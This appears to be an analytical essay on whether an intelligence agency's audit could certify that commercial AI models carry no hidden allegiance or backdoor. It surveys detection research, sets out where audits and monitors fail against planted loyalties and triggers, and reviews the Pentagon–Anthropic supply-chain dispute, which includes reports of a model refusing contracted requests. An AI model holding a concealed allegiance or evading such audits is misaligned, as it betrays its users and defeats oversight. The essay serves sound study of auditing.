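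Twenty conversations are enough to detect a hidden allegiance only if it is blatant. Suppose a model recommends one company's product 55 percent of the time and a clean model recommends it 50 percent of the time. An auditor would need nearly 1,600 answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Even then, a difference of that size may be ordinary bias that nobody planted.

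### Conversations with the model

Talking to the model is the easiest method and requires only the access a customer has. Lamerton and Roger tried five fixed techniques on seven models with a planted loyalty to one politician. They asked each model directly whom it served, had it finish a revealing answer they had begun, and had it finish what looked like its own private notes. They also gave it raw text to continue outside the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They made 30 attempts with each technique on each model, and repeated the exercise with auditors who started with different amounts of information.

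| What the auditor knew beforehand | Attempts | Verified detections |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 1,050 | 0 |
| Models can be secretly loyal to somebody | 1,050 | 0 |
| The condition that sets off this loyalty | 1,050 | 0 |
| The principal | 1,050 | About 31 (3 percent) |

The third row is perhaps the most discouraging. An auditor who knew exactly when the model would misbehave, but not for whose benefit, still found nothing. When the auditor knew the principal, the best result for any technique on any one model was 17 percent, from direct questions.

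The two researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor in which another language model plays the user over several turns. Petri's scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from untrained ones until it was given both the principal and the condition. Even then, the smallest trained model showed the loyal behaviour in 8 of 20 audits, while its untrained counterpart gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 because it responded badly to extreme requests.

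It is easier to confirm a suspected allegiance than to discover one without a lead. Lamerton and Roger tested the five techniques with full knowledge of the loyalty, then substituted other politicians' names. For one of the models, 18 percent of attempts produced a detection when the true principal was named, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the other politicians. An auditor with a tip from an informant could run the same comparison.

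All of these figures are rates per attempt on small research models, so they are not the odds that a full audit succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance, an auditor who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. A run of 30 failures also doesn't prove that a technique is useless, since this would happen one time in twenty even if the true success rate were nearly 10 percent. But the attempts were not independent, because the researchers used ten prompts three times each, and repeating a question that doesn't work may not help.

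The experiment was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because the researchers already knew what the hidden loyalty was. An AI judge with a full description of the loyalty flagged 106 conversations from the fixed techniques, and the researchers rejected 35 of these after reading them. An auditor without the description would have to decide which of many strange remarks to believe.

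#### Automated investigators

Better conversational tools have since produced better results, though on a different kind of target. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours for auditors to practise on. The models cover 14 behaviours, each in four versions, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. All the models resist describing their behaviour when asked. An AI investigator questions a model at length and then submits ten guesses, and the researchers count a success if any of them is right.

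The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best of the added tools. That tool generated up to 100 varied pieces of text at a time for the model to continue outside the chat format, then returned all the continuations to the investigator.

These rates somewhat overstate how well an auditor would do, because several of the behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary answers. Allowing ten guesses also inflates the rates, since an auditor could hardly accuse a company of ten different allegiances and claim success when one proved correct.

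The averages combine very different results for models that had learned the same behaviours in different ways. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Someone auditing a commercial model cannot tell beforehand which group the model resembles.

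### What deeper access adds

The best-known test of how auditors' access affects what they find is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring system that developers use to reward good answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

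The successful teams combined several methods, including inspecting the model's internal workings, trying unusual prompts and searching the training data. Asking the model directly did not work, and Lamerton and Roger report that it had a success rate of zero under realistic conditions.

This is good evidence that access matters, but it comes from one model and four teams, and the fourth team may have had bad luck as well as restricted access. The objective was also fairly easy to find because it affected dozens of the model's small habits. A loyalty to one politician that appears in only one kind of conversation leaves far fewer clues.

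Auditors did worse in a later exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute, where they looked for models that deliberately performed below their ability. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors tried ten methods, some of which used the models' internal workings or trained the models further, and that none reliably identified those models.

### Inspecting the internal workings

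While a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. An auditor with access to the model's weights can record these activations, hoping they reveal an allegiance that the model's answers do not.

One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features that people can label, such as "government regulation". Sheshadri and colleagues tested an investigator on a model with a planted bias against laws on AI. In one version of the model, the investigator identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance that helped it decide what to ask. With each of two conversational tools, it identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

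Across all 56 models, no tool for internal inspection matched the best conversational one. With one tool, which altered the model's activations and was meant to make it more honest, the success rate fell to 22.3 percent, below the rate for plain chat. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on them.

A tool that works for one behaviour may not work for another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that handled clinical questions and had an AI auditor look for them. All three of its internal tools helped to uncover bias about race, but one made bias about age harder to uncover.

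#### Training a model to describe itself

Shenoy and colleagues made several hundred models with known planted behaviours, all from the same original model, and used them to train a small add-on called an introspection adapter. With the adapter attached, a model tends to describe its own planted behaviour when asked. The adapter also works, though less reliably, on models with behaviours that were not in its training examples.

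On the AuditBench models, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59 percent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53 percent. But Sheshadri and colleagues corrected an error in some of their models, repeated their experiments, and now report 58.0 percent for their best tool. The adapter's lead may therefore be very small.

The adapter's main weakness is that it produces false reports. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to make it report one anyway. This is serious in an audit of a commercial product, because a false accusation could ruin a company. The adapter can also miss a model's objective. On a replica of the model from the four-team experiment, it brought out 16 of 52 planted or related habits, but never the objective behind them.

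The adapter mostly detects what somebody has added to an original model since the adapter's makers obtained it. In one test, models described two behaviours in 22 and 26 percent of their answers when the behaviours were later additions, but in only 8 and 10 percent when the original model already had them. This is a further problem for anyone auditing a developer, because a company that trains its own model from the beginning could have put the allegiance in the original.

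The newest result, from Google DeepMind, improves the method but does not remove these limits. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that earlier adapters soon memorised the models they learned from and did worse on models trained with different settings. They blended pairs of models to create extra examples, which raised the rate of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. This rate is not the same measure as the investigator's success rate, so the gain cannot be added to the 59 percent.

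#### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Other methods need no guess about the behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary requests. Because those requests do not set off the hidden behaviour, the clean model never learns to imitate it. They then run both models on a wider range of requests and measure the gap between their activations. For each group of requests, they calculate

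*z* = (average gap for the group − average gap for harmless requests) / standard deviation for harmless requests

A high *z* suggests that the suspect is doing something its imitator never learned. Requests close in meaning to the trigger also tend to score high, so an auditor may be able to work out the trigger by reading the highest-scoring requests.

The results varied widely. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans, *z* was about 204. Another model slanted its answers towards redistributing wealth when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. That model comes closest to having a hidden allegiance, and its *z* of about 7 was the lowest of the eight planted backdoors. A score of 7 is still clearly distinguishable from the scores of harmless requests. But the researchers had specified by hand a few groups of test requests close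 to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An auditor whose collection lacked them would have less evidence to work with.

The method also depends on a clean comparison model. If the public model has the same allegiance as the suspect model, the gap between them could be small, and the auditor could miss the allegiance.

#### Scanners and probes

Microsoft's scanner, called *Trigger in the Haystack*, assumes no knowledge of the trigger. It identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen models is a small sample for judging false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

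The scanner works by getting a model to repeat training examples it has memorised. When Haselhorst and colleagues ran it on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorised examples. A hidden allegiance is an even harder case because it need not have any fixed output.

A probe is a simple formula that sorts a model's activations into two classes, such as normal and suspicious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which probes detected the hidden behaviour of a model with a known backdoor, although the researchers had built the probes without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probes scored above 99 percent on a standard measure of how well a test separates two classes. But such a probe detects that a model is about to misbehave, so it can only respond to an input that triggers the behaviour. It would be more useful for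 monitoring a model in daily use than for certifying one before release.

Testing may also have a limit that better tools cannot remove. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that certain simple classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with the full weights and training data.

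### Screening the training data

An auditor who has the training data can look for the cause of an allegiance as well as its effects. Lamerton and Roger mixed their planted conversations into ordinary ones in three proportions. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had a small commercial model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5, without telling it anything about loyalty.

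| Share of planted conversations | Planted conversations to expect in 100 | Given the top rating | Planted, among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

This was much better than the results of the fixed conversational techniques without the principal's name. The published figures give the proportion of top-rated conversations that were planted, but not the proportion of planted conversations that the screening caught. Based on the number of planted conversations expected in each sample, it probably missed more than half. A single planted conversation is enough to start an investigation, and a real audit would cover far more than 100 conversations, so these misses are less serious than they may seem.

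False alarms would be a greater burden at that scale. If 3 percent of a million conversations received the top rating, someone would have to examine 30,000, most of them harmless.

The planted conversations were also easy to spot, because in many of them the assistant encouraged violence or sabotage. Conversations that gently favoured one supplier's products might all receive a 1. Lamerton and Roger cite research suggesting that training data can pass this kind of screening entirely and still change a model's behaviour.

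### Records of who trained the model

Screening covers only the data that the developer hands over. To judge whether that data is complete, the auditor needs records of what went into each stage of training, who could change it, and which version of the model came out. With these records, the auditor might discover that an employee added a batch of data without approval, or that the model on sale is not the one the auditor examined. The records are much weaker evidence against the company itself, because the company writes them. No published experiment appears to have measured how often such records expose a planted allegiance.

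Mathematical proofs could in principle replace some of this trust. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways a trainer could prove that it had correctly run an agreed training procedure. A checker would almost certainly reject a model made any other way. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor by choosing them. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training itself.

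Such a proof works for a customer who designs the training and only rents the computers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, and they leave it unsolved. Commercial AI developers choose both the data and the training procedure, so a proof that a company had followed its own plan would not show that the plan was innocent.

### What an honest auditor could sign

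Nobody could honestly certify today that a model has no hidden allegiance, even an auditor with no reason to keep quiet. The best tools miss about two in five of the behaviours planted in research models, and most of the notable successes involved behaviours cruder than a carefully designed allegiance would be. An auditor also cannot estimate the chance of having missed something, because the detection rates come from behaviours that researchers chose, and nobody knows how closely a real allegiance would resemble them.

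An auditor can vouch for the work done. That means naming the exact version of the model and stating what access the developer gave. An auditor who had only conversed with the model should say so prominently, given what happened to the fourth team. It also means listing the principals and situations covered, and reporting how the same methods performed on models with known planted behaviours, including how often they accused innocent ones. With the weights, the training data and the developer's cooperation, the strongest statement would be something like this:

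> We examined the version of the model identified below for 30 days, using its weights and the training data and records that the developer gave us. We looked for allegiance to the principals and in the situations listed in the annex, and found no evidence of any. The annex also gives how often our methods found planted behaviours in research models and how often they raised false alarms. The research models may be easier to audit than this one. Our methods can miss an allegiance, especially a subtle one or one to a principal we did not consider, so we do not certify that the model has no hidden allegiance.

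## What a pass from the NSA would be worth

Suppose the AI Security Center examined a commercial model for 30 days, with the weights and the company's cooperation, and the NSA then published a pass. A customer could rely on the pass only if the agency had looked for the right allegiance, had been able to find it, and would have told the public if it had found it. A university laboratory with no secrets to protect would most likely fail at the second step. The NSA could fail at any of the three, and the customer could not tell from the pass that it had.

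### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up, because nobody knows how common hidden allegiances are. Suppose 2 percent of models have one, and the agency's tests find 60 percent of those and never flag a model without one. Out of 10,000 models, 200 then have a hidden allegiance, and the agency finds 120 of them if it looks for every kind. The value of a pass depends on how many of its findings the agency announces.

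| What the agency does | Allegiances announced | Models passed | Passed models with an allegiance | Chance of an allegiance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces every finding | 120 | 9,880 | 80 | 0.8% |
| Announces half of its findings | 60 | 9,940 | 140 | 1.4% |
| Announces nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |
| Announces every finding, but tests only for foreign principals, who are behind half of the allegiances | 60 | 9,940 | 140 | 1.4% |

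In general, let *p* be the chance of an allegiance before the test, *L* the chance that the agency looks for it, *F* the chance that it finds it after looking, and *T* the chance that it tells the public after finding it. The chance that a model with a pass has an allegiance is then

*p*(1 − *LFT*) / (1 − *pLFT*)

The agency in the last row is completely candid, yet its passes are worth no more than those of an agency that hides half of its findings. A pass from it lowers the chance of a foreign allegiance from 1 percent to 0.4 percent but leaves the chance of any other allegiance at 1 percent.

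Better tools do not easily make up for withholding findings. With the same starting chance of 2 percent, a civilian auditor that found only 40 percent of allegiances but announced them all would leave a risk of 1.2 percent. If the NSA found 60 percent, it would have to announce at least two-thirds of its findings to do as well.

A customer could not learn how candid the agency was by counting its past passes. The candid agency in the example passes 9,880 models and the silent one passes all 10,000, so nearly every pass is true in both cases. Published findings would be better evidence, since each is a case where the agency chose to disclose what it found. But it might publish only the findings it had least use for.

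Real tests also raise false alarms. If the tests in the example wrongly flagged 1 percent of the clean models, they would flag 98 clean models in addition to the 120 correctly flagged. A refusal to pass a model therefore deserves as much scrutiny as a pass.

### The case for the NSA as auditor

The best reason to have the NSA audit a model is that it may already know whom the model serves. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, an auditor using fixed conversational techniques found nothing until it knew the principal. The NSA might learn from an intercepted message that a foreign service had recruited an engineer at an AI company, or had filled websites with text meant for a training set. No university or private auditor can legally obtain such a lead.

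A lead like this also makes the search much smaller. Testing one named principal instead of 200 takes 1,000 conversations rather than 200,000. The examiners could use the saved effort for longer conversations, or for enough repetitions to detect a slight bias.

The agency also knows how intelligence services disguise their work. When it rigged the Crypto AG machines, it chose flaws that could pass for mistakes. Somebody with that experience might investigate a model defect that an ordinary tester would blame on poor training data.

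NSA examiners have security clearances, so a colleague in signals intelligence can tell them why they should test for a particular principal. An auditor without a clearance would have to be given the name without explanation, or hidden in a long list, and could not judge how much effort to spend on it. Cleared staff can also study the versions of a model that run on classified networks.

Finally, the NSA uses these models itself, so a disloyal model would harm the agency, whereas an auditor paid by a company may want to keep its client happy. Defense One quoted Tim Kosiba, the deputy director, as saying that the agency's use of AI "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" for compliance with the law. A subtly slanted summary can comply with every surveillance law, but people who read a model's output every day may notice oddities that a short examination would miss.

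This self-interest is a safeguard, but it covers the government's version of a model better than the public's. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used "Claude Gov", a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, since March 2025. The government and commercial versions behave differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. The NSA could come to trust the version on its own computers without learning much about the one a hospital uses.

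### Four possible principals

The agency's advantages are very uneven across principals, and so are its reasons to stay silent.

#### A foreign state

The NSA would certainly look for an allegiance to China or Russia, because such an allegiance threatens the systems the agency protects and finding one would give it intelligence about a rival. The agency would be more likely than any other auditor to find one, but it is less certain that it would tell the public.

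Suppose the NSA finds that a foreign service has tampered with a popular American model so that a trigger phrase makes it write a security hole into a program. If the agency tells the developer, the developer can remove the trigger or withdraw the model. But the foreign service then learns that its operation has failed and may work out how the Americans discovered it. If the lead came from a recruited official or an intercepted line, the NSA could lose that source.

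If the agency stays silent, it can watch for people who type the phrase, since they probably work for the foreign service. It can also use the phrase against a foreign ministry whose programmers rely on the model. Meanwhile, companies and hospitals keep using programs that the foreign service can break into.

A strong reply to these temptations is that an adversary knows about a foreign trigger from the start, so the belief in NOBUS cannot justify keeping it secret. When the NSA finds a flaw in a router, it can hope that nobody else knows about it, as it presumably hoped with EternalBlue. Officials who applied the equities process criteria in good faith ought to disclose a foreign trigger more readily than an ordinary software flaw. The NSA would probably tell the developer in many of these cases, but it might first spend months exploiting what it knew.

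Those months matter more once the agency issues passes. In the equities process, the government can withhold a flaw without saying anything about the product, but an agency that regularly certifies models cannot stay silent so easily. If the NSA had passed the last 50 models and refused the next one without explanation, the foreign service would suspect that its trigger had been found. To keep the discovery secret, the NSA would have to issue a pass it knew to be false, delay the result on some pretext, or refuse some models that had no trigger as cover.

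The current arrangements would do little to expose a false pass. In the opinion article *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where officials publish criteria and keep records that courts and outside experts can eventually review. The order concerns tests of hacking ability, but if the government tested for allegiance under the same rules, the public would have only the NSA's word for the result.

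#### The developer or an insider

A lone employee who plants an allegiance in a model for private gain harms the company as well as its customers. The NSA would have little reason to protect such a person, and the company would want to know. Most likely, the NSA would warn the company privately, the company would repair the model, and the NSA would pass the repaired version. That pass could be accurate, but customers who had used the earlier version might never learn that it had given them slanted advice.

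If the company's leaders planted the allegiance, the NSA loses much of its advantage. Its powers of interception are for foreign intelligence, and American law restricts its surveillance of Americans, so it could not simply read an American chief executive's messages to find out whom the model was meant to serve. It would have to rely on the same tests as everyone else, and on training data and records that the suspects had supplied.

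The NSA might also not look very hard, because it depends on these companies for its own models. An examiner who proposed testing a model for loyalty to its developer would be asking the agency to treat a valued supplier as a suspect. A public accusation could end the relationship and would embarrass every department that had bought the model. If the agency found such loyalty, it might well stop using the model and say nothing, which would protect the government but not the model's other customers.

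#### The NSA or an allied service

When the NSA is the principal, a pass from it is worth nothing. If the agency had planted an allegiance, it would not announce it, so it would issue the same pass either way. This holds even if one does not believe that the NSA has planted one.

Even honest examiners might be useless here. Managers could hide an operation of this kind from the AI Security Center with rules like Bullrun's against asking about sources, or they could leave the NSA off the list of principals to test for. If the examiners found the allegiance by accident, their report would go to a director who was also responsible for the operation. An allegiance to an allied service would raise similar difficulties, because the NSA might have learned of it in confidence from a partner whose cooperation it needs.

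A pass could even be a bad sign if the agency chose which models to certify, because it would want a model it had tampered with to sell widely. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that it had tampered with one model in 1,000, and that it passed every tampered model but only a tenth of the rest. A model that passed would then have about a 1 percent chance of having been tampered with, up from 0.1 percent. The agency could avoid this suspicion by testing every model that met a published rule.

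Foreign buyers have the most reason to worry about the NSA. Hickok predicts that very few foreign governments will trust it to certify AI systems for their use. She cites no survey or official statement in support, but a government that remembers Crypto AG would need persuading.

#### The American political leadership

An allegiance to the president or the party in power would be one of the easier ones to test for, because the examiners could list the likely principals in a few minutes. The harder tasks would be getting permission to look and deciding whom to tell.

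If an NSA examiner found that a model secretly favoured the president, the finding would go up a chain of command that ends with the president. The examiner could instead go to the agency's inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Either might act, but a classified complaint would take time and might never become public.

An NSA director who published an unwelcome finding about the president would have to expect a quick reaction. In February 2026, when Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products, several agencies issued orders within hours.

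The opposite danger is that political leaders could choose the principals to suit themselves. They might order thorough tests for loyalty to their opponents, to a disliked company or to a foreign rival, and none for loyalty to themselves. Every resulting pass could be accurate for the principals tested. The last row of the table describes such an agency. The public could detect the problem only if the NSA published its list of principals.

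### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the dispute behind Trump's announcement, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has acted as a company's customer, its opponent in court and the judge of its reliability. The NSA did not write the assessment at the centre of the case, so the dispute is not evidence about the agency's honesty.

#### How the dispute arose

The Pentagon was satisfied with Anthropic until 2026. Its counterintelligence and security agency had vetted the company for 18 months and given it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the department and Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept a contract permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

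On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

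Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump issued his order to the agencies, and Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. The written assessment supporting the designation came on the next working day, 2 March, in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say they were "very close" to an agreement.

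#### The arguments

Michael warned in his memo that the department would be operating a black box that belonged to a hostile party and "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited Anthropic's contract demands, its statements to the press, and an occasion when one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

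Anthropic answered that it could not access or alter a model once the department had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Government lawyers then said the real danger was instead that the company might poison a future version. They conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings a buyer cannot inspect, but maintained that the department could no longer trust Anthropic.

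The company also pointed out that its restrictions were written into the contract for anyone to read and that it had offered to help the department change suppliers. In its brief, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026), it said Hegseth "did not discover malicious code, hidden access, or covert ties to a foreign adversary."

#### Two courts, two answers

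Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on the first statute. She held that it covers covert sabotage and subversion by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post.

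The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. That act also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no malice. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic trains Claude and admits building restrictions into it, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse work the contract allowed.

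In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the ruling. The firm says the majority relied partly on requests that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The majority excused the lack of advance notice because the department faced an urgent situation, with war against Iran beginning within days. It also found that the failed negotiations, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the designation. That is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding of retaliation, even though the two courts applied different statutes.

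Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the appeals court's decision does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case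 Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

#### What the case means for a pass

Neither court decided whether Claude has a hidden allegiance, and nobody presented evidence that it has one. The Pentagon mentioned an audit of Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions but did not claim that the audit had found any. A declared restriction is the opposite of a hidden allegiance, because the customer can read it before buying, but the appeals court interpreted the law as treating both as forms of manipulation. An examiner working for the Pentagon could therefore face pressure to fail a model for limits its maker had announced.

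The Pentagon's worry about black boxes was still reasonable. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that the department's tests before each new version would reveal any weakness Anthropic had introduced. In those tests, evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. The tests could easily miss a carefully hidden allegiance, because research auditors have done badly even with better methods. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But competitors' models are black boxes too, so this worry cannot explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

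The sequence of events is more troubling for a would-be certifier. A company that the department had vetted for 18 months became, in Michael's words, an "unacceptable national security threat" after a contract dispute and a weekend of paperwork. Two days after writing that, he was trying to close the deal. If a pass had been available, the department could have offered it as part of the settlement, and a later customer could not have known that it reflected a contract rather than a test.

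Outsiders know all this because the government filed its whole record on a public docket, where Lin could compare its claims with the dates and emails. A finding by the NSA would probably rest on classified tests and intercepted messages. A company could still challenge it in court, but it might not see the evidence against it, and its customers almost certainly would not.

### How far the cryptographic history applies

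The NSA and its incentives are much the same as they were in the history of cryptography. Only a few companies make the most advanced models, so an agency seeking the kind of secret cooperation described in the leaked budget documents would have few to approach, much as it did with cipher-machine manufacturers.

But the agency's technical position is weaker than it was in the days of DES. Private companies now build the leading models, and outside researchers publish most of the known methods for auditing them. Civilian auditors of AI models would depend on the agency for secret intelligence, but they would need its technical knowledge much less than NIST did when it standardized Dual EC.

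The NSA also supplied the two points in Dual EC itself, but it does not train the commercial models. To plant an allegiance in one, it would need a company's help, a recruited employee or poisoned data. The allegiance might not last, because according to Lin's order, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model as it would ordinary software and has to train a replacement. Dual EC remained in a standard for years with the same points, whereas somebody would have to plant an allegiance again in each new model or make sure the developer reused the tainted data. For the same reason, a trigger that the agency found and kept to itself would lose its value fairly soon, and a pass would go out of date just as quickly.

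The motive for weakening a cipher also differs from the motive for planting an allegiance in a model. A weak cipher lets the NSA read messages while the user's computer behaves normally, whereas an allegiance works only when the model acts for its principal, and the user can keep a copy of what it did. An agency that mainly wants information might find it simpler to intercept a foreign user's conversations with a model than to change the model's behaviour. The cryptographic record is therefore better evidence that the NSA would exploit a weakness in a model to spy than that it would plant a political loyalty in one.

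Such a weakness would also be harder to keep for American use alone. A trigger phrase in a language model works for anyone who learns it, without a secret key like the *d* of Dual EC. Someone who stole the weights could also retrain the model to serve another party, much as the Juniper intruder replaced the constant *Q*.

Wrongdoing would also be harder to prove, because a language model has no published equations like those that revealed the possible backdoor in Dual EC. If the NSA were guilty, it could describe whatever researchers found as an accident of training. It would also be unable to prove its innocence, and the fact that it was wrongly suspected of weakening the DES tables is a reason not to assume the worst.

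No one has found public evidence that the NSA has planted an allegiance in an AI model. This is only mildly reassuring, because the leaked documents that pointed to Dual EC appeared seven years after NIST published the standard, and the models have existed for much less time.

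## Arrangements that would make a certificate checkable

A pass looks the same whether the NSA found nothing, did not look, or withheld what it found. Congress could respond by moving the examiners out of the agency, adding a second tester, making the NSA publish its methods, or imposing legal duties on it. Governments have some experience with each, mostly for encryption and telephone equipment.

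### Putting the examiners in another agency

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the cipher office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service. In 1991 the government made it a separate office under the Interior Ministry, with the cipher office's former head, Otto Leiberich, as its first president. The BSI certifies products and warns the public about unsafe software. The BND answers to the Chancellery, so a serious dispute between the two agencies has to go to ministers. The Review Group's 2013 proposal to split the NSA would have gone less far, since both halves would have stayed in the Defense Department.

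Separation did not make the BND less aggressive, and the agency remained a secret owner of Crypto AG until 1993. The BSI still had a conflict of interest, because the Interior Ministry oversees it and also runs the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, which want to get into suspects' computers. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal papers indicating that the BSI had helped the police develop software for secretly searching computers, although the BSI had publicly denied working on it.

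France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies commercial products but has no mission to collect intelligence. Founded in 2009, it belongs to a secretariat that works for the prime minister, while the foreign intelligence service is part of the Armed Forces Ministry. Private laboratories test the products before ANSSI certifies them, much as they do for the NSA under NIAP. In 2025 the government brought ANSSI and three civilian research and testing bodies together in a national institute for evaluating AI.

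Britain kept both missions in one agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC's chief executive sits on GCHQ's board and reports to GCHQ's director. The defenders have some influence there. Under the procedure for disclosing flaws that GCHQ published in 2018, the NCSC's chief executive chaired the senior committee. For AI models, however, Britain chose a civilian tester, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

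An examiner at the BSI or ANSSI who found a hidden allegiance would report to a chief who had no offensive use for it. That should make disclosure more likely, though there is no published data comparing how often these agencies and the NSA disclose what they find. Separation also leaves the examiners dependent on the intelligence service for leads. A service that wanted to exploit an allegiance could withhold what it knew, and the separate agency would then issue a mistaken pass in good faith.

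### The British Huawei centre

The NCSC's work on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, is the best evidence that a body inside an intelligence agency can publish unwelcome results. BT, Britain's largest telephone company, began buying Huawei equipment for its network in 2005, and officials worried that China might use it for spying or sabotage. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but they needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. They read Huawei's source code and looked for weaknesses in products that British operators used.

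In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government set up an Oversight Board the next year. The head of GCHQ's cybersecurity arm, and later of the NCSC, chaired it. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telephone companies. The board's terms of reference, printed in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, required members to work by consensus but let GCHQ make the final decision if they disagreed. GCHQ also led the appointment of the evaluation centre's senior staff, and the NCSC approved its testing programme.

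Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, recruitment, purchasing or reports, and found only minor problems. But the auditors did not examine whether the centre was independent of GCHQ, and GCHQ's own staff judged the quality of the technical work.

#### Only limited assurance

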